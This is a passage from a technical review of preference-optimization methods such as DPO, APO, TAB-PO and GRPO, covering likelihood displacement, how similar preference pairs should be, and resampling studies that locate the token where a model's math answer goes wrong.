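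However, it is still an inference that the shared words were the ones that lost probability, because the map shows gradients and the probability curves cover only whole answers. The size of the effect is also hard to explain. In the free-logit calculation for the pencil problem, it took 35 suffix tokens to cancel the gain on the number, but here the single word "sentiment" was enough. Sharing weights across tokens may do more damage than that calculation allows for, or SFT may have left the label with little probability to gain, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

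### Why the two studies disagree

The two groups' theorems don't conflict. Yuan and colleagues' proof freezes the hidden state, and Razin and colleagues agree that the probability of a single chosen token can fall only if the hidden state changes. The experiments are harder to reconcile, because Yuan and colleagues don't mention freezing any part of GPT-2.

| | Razin and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
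|---|---|---|
| Models | OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3-8B | GPT-2 small |
| DPO data | one prompt, one pair | many statements, two labels |
| Answers seen in SFT | nine words, assigned partly at random | two labels, assigned by sentiment |
| Measure | largest fall between any two steps | curve over the whole of training |
| Chosen token | rises, then often falls | rises |

Part of the disagreement comes from how displacement is measured. The chosen token's probability rose between the start and end of training in at least four of Razin and colleagues' six settings, by between 0.18 and 0.86. Their formal definition of displacement also compares the model before and after training, so these four settings don't meet it on average. A smooth curve averaged over many examples could hide swings like those they found in single runs.

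The data may explain the rest. In the GPT-2 experiment, "Positive" was the chosen label for some statements and the rejected one for others, so training pushed the hidden state in opposite directions for different statements. With a single prompt, nothing opposes the push, and it can move the hidden state past the chosen word to its neighbors. SFT on two labels also leaves little probability for any third word, whereas Razin and colleagues' models had learned nine. Both explanations are conjecture, but running DPO on a single tweet, or on many of Razin and colleagues' prompts at once, would help test them.

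The optimizer might also explain the swings. Razin and colleagues' theory assumes infinitely small steps along the plain gradient, but they trained with RMSProp, which divides each gradient by its recent average size. The steps can therefore stay large after the gradient has become small. They got similar results with learning rates five times as high and half as high, so the effect doesn't depend on one setting. Opposite meanings don't prevent the drop, since "Yes" and "No" are as opposed as "Positive" and "Negative", and "Yes" still fell to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B.

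### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland had proposed a different cause, the squeezing effect, which favors answers that are already likely. Suppose that after "17 × 24 =" a model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to 398, 0.2 to 408 (the right answer), 0.09 to 428 and 0.01 to 418. A gradient step to lower only the log-probability of 418 reduces its logit by 0.99 and raises the logits of 398, 408 and 428 by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.09 (per unit of step size). After the softmax, the log-probability of 398 has risen by 0.17, while those of 408 and 428 have fallen by 0.33 and 0.44. Penalizing 418 makes the right answer less likely because the model already gave 398 a higher probability than either.

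DPO, however, pairs that penalty with a reward. Adding the push toward 408 changes 408's log-probability by 1 − 0.2 + 0.01 = +0.81. Razin and colleagues use this argument against Ren and Sutherland, who analyzed a model with a fixed hidden state. In that setting, the reward always outweighs the squeeze, so squeezing alone can't explain why a single chosen token's probability falls. The objection covers only one pair of one-token answers. In longer answers, the reward and the penalty act in different contexts after the error, so the reward needn't cancel the penalty.

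*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses the fixed-state model to study DPO, and treats the penalty as a training step with a negative learning rate. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that take images as well as text, and again traces the squeezing effect to rejected answers that were already improbable. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, squeezing also makes models repeat themselves more.

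Chen and colleagues attribute the squeezing effect to the equal weights that DPO puts on the two answers, and compare DPO with a loss called DIL-BCE, which sets each weight separately. The weight on the chosen answer is σ(−*a*) and the weight on the rejected one is σ(*b*), where *a* and *b* are the changes in their log-probabilities since the start of training. Both weights start at 0.5, so they are equal at first, as in DPO. If the chosen answer's log-probability then falls by 1 and the rejected one's by 2, the weights become 0.73 and 0.12, which makes the weight on the chosen answer six times as large. The loss corrects a fall in the chosen answer's probability after it has begun. On Mistral 7B, it lowered the probability of the rejected answer without pulling down the chosen one's the way DPO did.

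### Measuring similarity in longer answers

For answers of several tokens, Razin and colleagues' theory adds the similarity of the hidden states along the two answers. They reduce it to the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle S_c,S_r\rangle-\lVert S_c\rVert^2$$

Here *S<sub>c</sub>* is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and *S<sub>r</sub>* is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher score should mean more displacement. The formula simplifies the theory by weighting every pair of positions equally. The true weights depend on the model's predictions, and on average a little over 69% of them were positive.

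To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the chosen answers gained probability in the low-scoring groups, but the change was consistently less favorable as the score rose, and the high-scoring groups lost probability. Edit distance did not predict these changes. This doesn't contradict Pal and colleagues' finding that a small edit distance leads to displacement, because the answers in these datasets were written separately, so few pairs can differ by only one token.

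The score is less useful for one-token corrections. The hidden states in the two pencil answers are identical up to and including the one that predicts 408 or 418, so the score depends only on the closing sentence. If the number came last, the two sums would be equal and the score would be zero, whatever the numbers were. The score is also zero for both "No" over "Never" and "Yes" over "No", so it can't predict which of them goes wrong. The raw score also partly measures length. A long rejected answer raises it because almost all hidden states have positive inner products with one another.

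Razin and colleagues then tried to teach two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request from the model being trained. If only one answer was a refusal, they marked it as the better one. For over 70% of the requests both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out requests.

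Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead, and by more than adding a likelihood term to the loss did. This left about 18 of some 370 pairs, so the models also trained far less. Less training could explain why refusal rates didn't fall, but is unlikely to explain why they rose. The study didn't test a random 5% of pairs, which would have been a useful comparison. Training only on pairs of two refusals reproduced the drop in refusal rates, as did training only on pairs of two compliant answers. This is stronger evidence that similar answers caused the drop.

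### Nearly correct answers in reinforcement learning

GRPO also penalizes wrong answers. Deng, Ren and colleagues looked for displacement in GRPO, using three small models and competition mathematics questions, in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025). They sampled eight answers to each question and kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. For each of these, they made a single GRPO update from the original model and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answers.

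On many questions the likelihood of the right answers barely rose, and in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model it fell on a significant share of questions. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalties and trained on the right answers alone, the gains were much larger, often several times as large on the worst-affected questions. This tests cause more cleanly than any of the DPO experiments, because the answers and the starting model stayed the same and only the penalty changed.

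The wrong answers to the worst-affected questions were often nearly correct, or correct but in the wrong format. Penalizing every token of such an answer also penalizes the good reasoning in it. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theory to models that call search tools. It reports that the problem gets worse when wrong answers have hidden states similar to those of right answers, and when the model assigns the wrong answers a low probability.

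Dropping the penalties altogether is a poor remedy, since it lowered average performance by 1.3% compared with ordinary GRPO in Deng and colleagues' full training runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) similarly suggests that the penalty may partly explain why DPO generalizes better than SFT. Deng and colleagues instead weaken the penalty only on the tokens of a wrong answer that contribute most to lowering the probability of right answers. This improved results on mathematics benchmarks in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

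### From single tokens to long answers

With one-token answers, an experimenter can measure the probability of every alternative and see where the lost probability goes. Razin and colleagues could therefore tell whether probability lost by "No" went to "Yes" or to another spelling of "No". A long answer has too many alternatives to list. If the 408 answer to the pencil problem loses probability, that probability may go to "The school has 408 pencils" or to an answer that ends in 398, and the log-probability of the original answer is the same either way.

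Razin and colleagues argue that almost any displacement is catastrophic in mathematics because few answers are correct. Few final results are correct, but a solution that reaches 408 can be worded in many ways. A fall in the probability of one written solution is therefore weak evidence that a model has become worse at the problem. The refusal experiment avoids this difficulty by sampling new answers and checking whether they refuse, and mathematics needs the same kind of test. Toy experiments also can't show how often displacement does harm in ordinary training. Razin and colleagues don't claim that it always does, and they note that DPO has improved many models on general tasks.

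## Training comparisons: how similar the two answers should be

Developers who build preference pairs get conflicting advice about how similar the two answers should be. Some researchers recommend changing as little as possible. If two answers differ only in whether a number is 408 or 418, the model can't mistake tone or length for the reason one is better. Others warn that training on near-identical pairs can damage the chosen answer, because the text that follows the error is the same in both answers and loses probability in both. Razin and colleagues' filter follows this advice by dropping the pairs with the most similar hidden states. Training results support both views, but few of the experiments vary similarity alone.

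### Minimal revisions by a stronger model

Two answers written independently differ in many ways that have nothing to do with quality, and a preference label doesn't show which differences made one answer better. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, try to solve this credit assignment problem by changing how the pairs are made. Their method, CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), starts with an answer from the model in training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, then revises it for clarity, correctness and engagement. The original becomes the rejected answer and the revision the chosen one. In one example, about a table of five restaurants, the revision corrects the number of restaurants in Paris from two to three, but also rewords several sentences and adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

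They built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts:

| Dataset | Rejected answer | Chosen answer | Token overlap | Edit distance in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | Llama's | GPT-4-turbo's revision of it | 43% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | worse of two by Llama | better of the two | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | worse of two by other models | better of the two | 18% | 1,203 |
| Stronger Preferred | Llama's | GPT-4-turbo's own answer | 24% | 1,607 |

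Stronger Preferred is the control. GPT-4-turbo, the stronger model, also wrote its chosen answers, but without revising Llama's. If CLAIR helped only because GPT-4-turbo writes better answers, this dataset should help as much.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also designed new losses, called Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), that specify which way each answer's probability should move. Let *r<sub>c</sub>* be β times the change in the chosen answer's log-probability since the start of training, and *r<sub>r</sub>* the same for the rejected answer. APO-zero, the version for chosen answers that are better than the model's own, is

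$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma(r_c)+\sigma(r_r)$$

A second version, APO-down, lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers it more for the rejected one. It suits a model whose own answers are already better than the chosen ones.

Gradient entanglement still occurs with APO-zero. Each answer's gradient has a weight proportional to σ(*r*)(1 − σ(*r*)). This is 0.25 for both answers at the start, so the first step goes in the same direction as DPO's, but the weights separate later. With β = 0.1, if the chosen answer's log-probability has fallen by 10 and the rejected one's by 20, the weights are 0.197 and 0.105, so the push toward the chosen answer is weighted nearly twice as heavily as the push away from the rejected one. DPO's two weights would still be equal. This explanation fits the measured curves on held-out pairs, where DPO behaved like APO-zero in the first steps and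 then drifted down like APO-down.

The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained for 18 passes over each dataset and tested the model after every pass. These are the largest gains in points, on the June and August 2024 versions of the test:

| Dataset | DPO | APO-zero | SFT on the chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 / +5.05 | +7.65 / +5.95 | +0.65 / +2.70 |
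| On-policy judge | +4.00 / +5.20 | +4.65 / +5.35 | +0.65 / +4.20 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 | +2.45 / +5.05 |

The gain of 7.65 closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. This was the best of 18 checkpoints, and picking the best inflates any method's result. The average gain across the checkpoints was 2.93. CLAIR with APO-zero still had the highest average on both versions of the test.

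The control gives the strongest evidence that the contrast matters. SFT on the Stronger Preferred answers improved the model, so the answers themselves were good training material. DPO and APO-zero made the model worse with the same answers, so the harm must have come from setting them against Llama's. The August results also show that CLAIR's revisions were less useful than GPT-4-turbo's own answers as text to imitate. (The June results for SFT on the CLAIR and on-policy data are identical, including their averages and standard deviations, so one of them may be a copying error.)

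However, the experiment provides little evidence about one-token corrections, because the CLAIR pairs differ by 1,108 characters on average, only 12% less than pairs of answers that Llama wrote independently. The benefit also depends on the loss. With plain DPO, the CLAIR pairs did much worse than the on-policy pairs in June and about equally well in August.

### Useful differences and total differences

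A small edit distance is no help if the edit removes the difference that the model should learn. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, therefore divide the difference in quality between two answers by their distance:

$$\mathrm{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(\Delta)-0.5}{e+p+1}$$

Here Δ is the difference between the scores that a reward model gives the two answers, *e* is their edit distance in tokens, and *p* is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A high value means much of the difference between the answers is relevant.

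Huang and Goyal trained three small chat models with DPO on datasets with different average DCRM. A dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares chat answers. The correlation was −0.51 for edit distance alone and 0.43 for the reward difference alone. Datasets with closer pairs therefore tended to produce larger improvements, but the closest pairs often came from the model being trained, which may help for other reasons.

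One of their datasets, which resembles Stronger Preferred, always marks the answer from the stronger of two models as chosen. Training on it lowered the AlpacaEval score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model from 14.15 to 10.31. The chosen answers had consistent stylistic quirks, such as more emojis, and the trained model picked them up.

Similarity alone was a poor guide to choosing training pairs in an experiment by Huang and Goyal, which separates closeness from quality better than the correlations do. For each prompt, they took several existing answers by Llama 2 and chose the pair with the highest DCRM. Training on these pairs raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.57 to 22.41. When they left the reward difference out of the formula, and so picked the closest pairs, the score after training was only 14.81. Leaving out edit distance instead raised the AlpacaEval score from 22.41 to 24.04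 but lowered the score on Arena-Hard, another chat test, from 16.07 to 14.61.

The pencil pair would score very well on this measure. Its edit distance is one token, and if the model gives 408 a probability of 0.6 and 418 a probability of 0.1, *p* is 1.79. If the pair also had the average reward difference in the Llama 2 dataset, its DCRM would be about 40 times the average there. But if the reward model gives both answers the same score despite the wrong digit, DCRM is zero. The correlation also levels off at less than twice the Llama 2 average, and the datasets' average edit distances run from about 340 to 540 tokens, so the formula is untested on pairs this close.

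Other warnings about similar answers concern their quality or how often each is chosen, and don't necessarily apply to similar wording. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) argues that near-tied pairs weaken the training signal and produce conflicting gradients, but it means pairs with a small margin. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the distribution that minimizes DPO's loss when the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently:

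$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The functions π<sub>c</sub> and π<sub>r</sub> give the probability that an answer appears as the chosen or the rejected one. If they are nearly equal, the model has almost nothing to learn. In the pencil pair, the 408 answer is always chosen and the 418 answer always rejected, so the two functions differ as much as possible even though the answers differ by only one token.

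Pan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they kept the chosen answers fixed and replaced the rejected ones with answers closer or further away in reward score. The wider gap raised the AlpacaEval score by only 0.8 to 1.4 points, while better chosen answers with about the same gap raised it by 7.1 to 8.7 points. The experiment didn't vary the answers' wording separately from their reward scores, so it doesn't show whether a one-token change makes a good rejected answer.

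### Records that differ in a few labels

Fodeh and colleagues use pairs that are much closer to one-token corrections. Their models read a text and write records about it in JSON, which is full of brackets and repeated field names. In PV-Miner, the texts are messages between patients and clinicians, and each record has a category (the code), a finer category (the sub-code) and a quoted passage. In SciERC, the model lists the terms in a scientific text, the relations between them and the mentions that refer to the same thing. The tokens that determine whether a record is right make up about 20% of the output in PV-Miner and 13% in SciERC.

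Fodeh and colleagues build most of the wrong records from the model's own mistakes. They train the model with SFT, run it on held-out texts and count which labels it confuses. To make a rejected answer, they pick a record from a correct output, favoring labels that the model often gets wrong, and replace its label with one drawn in proportion to the model's past confusions. If the model has mislabeled a "Task" as a "Method" 30 times and as a "Material" 10 times, the replacement is "Method" about three times in four. The model is therefore likely to give the rejected token substantial probability. Other rejected answers omit a record, add an unsupported one or change a link between two terms. This procedure supplies 60% of the pairs, and the rest target ambiguities that experts identified.

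Their method, TAB-PO, adds a supervised term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAB-PO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\frac{\sum_t g_t\left(-\log\pi_\theta(y_{c,t}\mid x,\,y_{c,<t})\right)}{\max\left(1,\sum_t g_t\right)}$$

The gate *g<sub>t</sub>* is 1 when the model gives a token of the chosen answer a probability below a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. In the standard setting, τ is 0.87, λ is 0.5 and β is 0.5. DPO then gives each answer an initial weight of 0.25. If 408 is the only token below the threshold, the supervised term adds 0.5 to the weight on 408, making the push toward 408 three times as strong as the push away from 418. If ten tokens are below the threshold, each gets an extra 0.05.

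The gate protects single tokens better than whole answers. Suppose that 100 shared tokens each fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.88. None of them falls far enough to cross the threshold, so the term does not act, but their joint probability drops from 0.37 to about three in a million.

Fodeh and colleagues sorted the output tokens into decisive tokens, JSON punctuation, and other text such as field names, and measured how much of the gradient fell on each group. A noticeable share fell on punctuation and field names under DPO and its variants, while TAB-PO put more on the decisive tokens. The gate was also most active on those tokens, especially early in training.

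These measurements confirm that the loss works as designed, but they can't show that the shift caused the better results, because the supervised term is built to add gradient to uncertain tokens. They also don't include the probability of the correct labels under plain DPO, which would directly test whether near-identical pairs make the chosen answer less likely.

### Results against other losses

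Fodeh and colleagues compared TAB-PO with six other preference losses on six Llama and Qwen models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. With three scores for PV-Miner and four for SciERC, that makes 42 comparisons against the best of the other losses. TAB-PO won 39, and all three losses were on finding the right passage of text, not on labels or links. The table gives the average change from SFT over the six models in F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall:

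| Loss | Codes | Sub-codes | Relations | Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| DPOP | −0.3 | +0.8 | +1.4 | +2.1 |
| TDPO | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| TI-DPO | +0.4 | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| TAB-PO | +4.5 | +6.2 | +7.9 | +10.1 |

DPOP is Pal and colleagues' remedy for a fall in the chosen answer's probability. TDPO and TI-DPO are token-level losses, and neither did consistently better than DPO. A token-level loss doesn't necessarily concentrate on the wrong token. Dutulescu and colleagues note that TDPO rewrites the objective in terms of tokens but still weights them all equally. TI-DPO gives more weight to tokens on which the output depends strongly, but these aren't necessarily the tokens where a penalty would hurt the chosen answer.

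Near-identical pairs may have weakened DPO's results, but we can't tell from this study because it had no comparison set of dissimilar pairs, and DPO might have done no better with those. On average DPO roughly matched SFT, though it made some models better and others worse. On PV-Miner codes, it lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 5.1 points and raised the 14-billion-parameter model's by 3.4.

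### Which part of TAB-PO helps

TAB-PO combines a preference loss on chosen and rejected records with extra supervised training on the correct ones. The gains could come mainly from the second part. The most useful test would be to keep the supervised term and remove the rejected records, but Fodeh and colleagues don't report one. Their ablations, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, give indirect evidence:

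| Setting | Sub-codes | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.64 | 38.65 |
| DPO | 70.68 | 39.56 |
| TAB-PO, λ = 0.1 | 76.99 | 45.04 |
| TAB-PO, λ = 0.5 (standard) | 78.08 | 46.67 |
| TAB-PO, λ = 2.0 | 80.81 | 46.80 |
| TAB-PO, τ = 0.25 | 48.58 | 43.13 |

Plain DPO is the closest comparison to TAB-PO without its supervised term. Even at a fifth of its standard weight, that term accounts for most of the gap between DPO and full TAB-PO. Increasing it to four times the standard weight raised the sub-code score further. Both results suggest that most of TAB-PO's improvement over DPO comes from the supervised training.

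The type of rejected record mattered less. Replacing swapped labels with missing records in the PV-Miner pairs lowered the sub-code score by 0.31, and replacing them with extra records lowered it by 0.20. A missing record changes far more tokens than a swapped label, so TAB-PO's success on PV-Miner hardly depended on the pairs being minimal. The type mattered somewhat more on SciERC, where some alternatives lowered the relation score by 1 to 2 points. Using three rejected outputs per text raised the PV-Miner sub-code score by 4.52. More varied mistakes may have helped, but each extra pair also repeats the correct output, so the supervised term is applied to it again.

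The collapse at τ = 0.25 is harder to explain. On PV-Miner the result was 22 points worse than plain DPO's, although a lower threshold selects fewer tokens and might be expected to bring the two closer. The cause may be that the supervised term averages over the selected tokens, so if only one token is below the threshold, it gets the whole weight of λ. A label marked as correct but given a probability under 0.25 may well be ambiguous or an annotation error, and the model would then train hardest on its least reliable examples. Fodeh and colleagues don't test this explanation.

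Adding extra weight on the decisive tokens in the preference loss to TAB-PO raised the sub-code score by 1.5 points and the relation score by 0.4. One might expect a larger gain if the main problem were the spread of gradient over punctuation, although the supervised term may already have fixed much of that.

### Small edits that help, and a test that could settle the dispute

*Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows that near-identical pairs can be useful for training on mathematics. Its method, RISE, has a model insert mistakes, such as a wrong number or a missing term, into the steps of its own correct solutions. Each edit changes about ten tokens. RISE then applies DPO to the correct and edited versions of a single step, given the same earlier steps. It also trains on ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions, and adds a small likelihood term when a correct text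 becomes less likely than it was at the start of training.

| Training data and loss | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.2 | 48.3 |
| Full solutions only | 58.2 | 49.9 |
| Edited steps only | 58.1 | 50.3 |
| Both, without the likelihood term | 59.4 | 50.7 |
| Both, with the likelihood term | 59.9 | 51.0 |

The scores are percentages on MATH, a set of competition problems. The edited steps alone helped about as much as full solutions, and the improvement on new problems is evidence of learning in sense (b). Xu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify the first error in each wrong solution. RISE reduced wrong substitutions and missing terms, while DPO on full solutions did not. The likelihood term added only 0.3 to 0.5 points on MATH. But no run used plain DPO on the edited steps alone, so the full solutions may have limited any damage.

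These edits may have done so little harm because of where the pair ends. In RISE, the answers stop at the end of the edited step, so little shared text follows the mistake. A SciERC output can be up to 3,112 tokens long, so a wrong label near the beginning may have thousands of shared tokens after it. According to the derivation for the pencil problem, such a SciERC pair has far more text that can lose probability.

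The two lines of advice would then be compatible. A small edit removes irrelevant differences from the training signal, which is the purpose of CLAIR. It can still lower the probability of the chosen answer if the loss covers a long shared suffix and does nothing to keep that probability up. CLAIR's pairs did best with a loss that does keep it up, which is consistent with this explanation but also with others.

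An experimenter could test how similar the two answers should be by keeping the prompts and chosen answers fixed and varying only the rejected answers: one wrong token, one wrong step, or a wrong solution written from scratch. Each set would need three runs: plain DPO, DPO with a loss that stops at the end of the error, and DPO with an added likelihood term. SFT on the chosen answers alone would show how much the rejected answers contribute. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), which trains a model on the corrected span of its own failed answers, gives a DPO version of its loss but leaves the comparison to future work.

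If the derivations carry over to full training, training on pairs that differ by one token should work worst with plain DPO when the corrected number is followed by a long explanation that depends on it. It should work much better when the answer or the loss ends at that number. If it worked badly in every run, the similarity between the two answers would be the cause.

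## Resampling and masking experiments: which token loses the answer

The training comparisons are based on the assumption that the place to correct an answer is where the right and wrong texts diverge. Researchers can test this on a model's own wrong answers. They cut an answer after each token, have the model write the rest many times, and record the share of continuations that reach the right result. That share estimates the model's chance of success from that point.

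Suppose a model solving the pencil problem writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 78, 340 + 78 = 418". The 78 should be 68. If 60 of 64 continuations from just before 78 reach the correct answer, 408, but only 2 of 64 from just after it do, the model lost the answer at 78. A model that often rechecks its work might still reach 408 in 40 of 64 continuations after 78. It would then lose the answer later, perhaps when it writes 418 and stops.

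### Critical tokens and written mistakes

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, ran this procedure on wrong answers by Llama 3 8B, 100 of them to problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 100 to problems from MATH. They sampled 64 continuations after every token. The critical token is the first one that meets two conditions:

- None of the 64 continuations after it reaches the right result.
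- After every later token, fewer than 5% do, which means at most three of 64.

They found such a token in all 100 MATH answers and in 99 of the GSM8K answers. That is less surprising than it sounds. Once a model has written a wrong final result, it has almost no way back, so nearly every wrong answer must contain a critical token somewhere. The informative part is where it falls. Lin and colleagues compared its position with the token that human annotators had marked as the error:

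| Position of the critical token | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| At the marked error | 35 | 13 |
| Before it | 33 | 56 |
| After it | 32 | 31 |

The two places differed in 65% of the GSM8K answers and 87% of the MATH answers. Even among plain calculation errors, where one would most expect them to match, they differed in 57% of cases for GSM8K and 80% for MATH.

The critical token, where the answer is lost, is therefore often not where the text is wrong. When it comes before the mistake, the model has written nothing false yet but has started a solution it can't finish correctly. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, no continuation after the word "owed" reached the right result, while many did when the model had to write another word, such as "paid". On the pencil problem, the equals sign in "17 × 24 =" could be the critical token for a model that multiplies well in steps but badly in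 one go. When the critical token comes after the mistake, the model could still have caught the error but didn't.

A training pair that replaces 78 with 68 corrects the text but may leave the choice that mattered most unchanged. There is also no standard position to correct. *InT* (2026), which trains models on corrections they write for their own wrong steps, found first mistakes at many different points in wrong answers.

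### What the zero rule can and can't show

Some of the mismatch comes from the definition. If success falls from 90% to 3% at the number 78 and from 3% to zero at the comma after it, the comma is the critical token, although nearly all of the drop came at the number. This may be why 15 of the 100 critical tokens in GSM8K were punctuation marks.

Recovery may still be possible after zero successes in 64 tries, because a true success rate of 4.6% would produce 64 failures in a row about one time in twenty. The rule can therefore pick a token slightly too early as well as too late.

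Lin and colleagues then banned the critical token, so the model had to write something else there and continue. About 30% of single attempts reached the right result, and for over 90% of the answers at least one of 64 attempts did. The second figure is high partly because of how the critical token is defined. At least one continuation from the token just before it must have succeeded, or that earlier token would have been the critical one.

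The 30% is more informative, but it measures success with the critical token banned, which is higher than the model's success rate just before that token. If the model writes 78 with probability 0.9 and never recovers from it, while the alternatives succeed 30% of the time, its success rate before the token is only 3%. Banning the token excludes the 90% of cases in which the model would have written 78 again.

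*Finding the Cracks* (2026) uses paraphrases of the problem to pick out candidate critical tokens in the early steps of 100 wrong MATH answers. Replacing those candidates improved accuracy much more than replacing randomly chosen tokens. The random replacements serve as a control, because replacing any token might help by giving the model another chance.

### Sudden drops in the chance of success

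Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for the drop itself and didn't require success to reach zero. Their test compares the estimated success probability before a token with that after it, and flags the token if

$$\hat p_{t-1}-\hat p_t>0.1+1.645\,\mathrm{SE}_t$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference. With 64 continuations per position, a drop has to be at least 18 to 24 percentage points, depending on where it starts. In 1,610 answers by seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, they found 709 such cliff tokens. In one of them, Llama 3.1 8B factorized 1,092 and wrote a second 7 where a 3 belonged, so the cliff fell on the mistake itself.

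Of the 358 answers that contained at least one cliff, 32.4% still ended with the right result. The share was 52% for Qwen3-8B and 28% for Qwen3-0.6B, which suggests that larger models recover more often. In one answer to a 2025 AIME problem, the success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to redo its arithmetic. Neither drop occurred at the number the model had miscalculated.

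Ko and colleagues sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff in each wrong answer. On GSM1K, a newer set of problems in the style of GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 60% of the time from before the cliff and 23% from after it. Cutting before the first cliff also recovered more answers than cutting before the critical token in 18 of 19 comparisons. The definitions make this outcome more likely, since a cliff can only occur where the success probability is at least 0.18, while a critical token needs only a single success before it.

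Many of the cliffs are probably noise. The success probability before a token is an average over every possible next token, weighted by its probability. A token with probability *q* can therefore lower the success probability by at most 1 − *q*. Ko and colleagues call a cliff deterministic when the model gave the token a probability above 99%. The true drop at such a cliff can't exceed one percentage point, yet the test flagged a drop of at least 18 points. These drops must come from chance or from a difference between generating a text and feeding it back into the model, which Zhang lists as a separate source of noise. Deterministic cliffs make up 48% of the cliffs in Qwen3-8B and about 29% overall.

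Two other results point the same way:

- In six of 14 combinations of model and dataset on GSM1K and MATH500 (500 test problems from MATH), the gap between fresh continuations from before and after the cliff was smaller than 18 points, the least that counts as a cliff. For Qwen3-4B on GSM1K it was 2 points, although that figure rests on four answers.
- When Ko and colleagues compared success only at every fourth token, they caught 41% of the cliffs. They attribute this partly to quick recoveries, but chance dips at single positions would look the same.

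The threshold limits the false alarm rate per token, not per answer. If the true success probability stays at 0.5, the test gives about three false alarms per thousand tokens.

### Training on single tokens at the drop

Ko and colleagues also trained on these positions, so their work is one of the few direct tests of one-token corrections in mathematics. They collected cliffs in answers to the GSM8K training problems and ran 64 continuations for each of the ten most likely tokens at each cliff. They used every alternative that didn't cause a drop as a chosen token and the cliff token as the rejected one. The DPO loss covered only that position, so it included no shared suffix whose probability could fall.

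They trained three models separately on deterministic cliffs, on uncertain cliffs (where the token was the model's first choice but other tokens were plausible) and on sampled-off cliffs (where sampling picked a token other than the model's first choice). The uncertain and sampled-off pairs raised accuracy on GSM8K, GSM1K and MATH500 in all three models, and by more than the deterministic pairs did. The test problems were new, so this is learning in sense (b).

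On held-out cliffs, training lowered the probability of the cliff token by up to 5.0 points for uncertain cliffs and 2.7 for sampled-off ones, but moved it by at most 0.06 points for deterministic ones. Ko and colleagues explain that a model's near-certain choice is hard to change. That is true, since a token with a probability of 99.9% must lose almost 7 units of logit relative to the alternatives to fall to 50%. But if deterministic cliffs are mostly noise, there was also nothing to correct at those positions, and they serve as an unplanned control. The two smaller models improved a little even on these pairs, so part of the benefit may not depend on finding where the answer was lost.

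### A cheap estimate and the cDPO loss

Resampling costs too much for most training sets. An answer of *T* tokens with *N* continuations at each position takes about *NT*²/2 generated tokens, which came to an average of 581,425 for Lin and colleagues' GSM8K answers and 7.6 million for the MATH ones. They therefore devised an estimate that needs no continuations. They train one copy of the model on right answers and another on common wrong answers, and compare the probabilities that the two copies give each token of a wrong answer. In the setting they used, the score of a token is

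$$s_t=\frac{1}{Z}\cdot\frac{P_{+}(y_t)^2}{P_{-}(y_t)}$$

where *P*<sub>+</sub> comes from the copy trained on right answers, *P*<sub>−</sub> comes from the other copy, and *Z* makes the scores of all possible tokens sum to one. A low score marks a likely critical token. Their loss, cDPO, is DPO with each token of the rejected answer weighted by 1 − *s<sub>t</sub>*. The chosen answer keeps its full weight.

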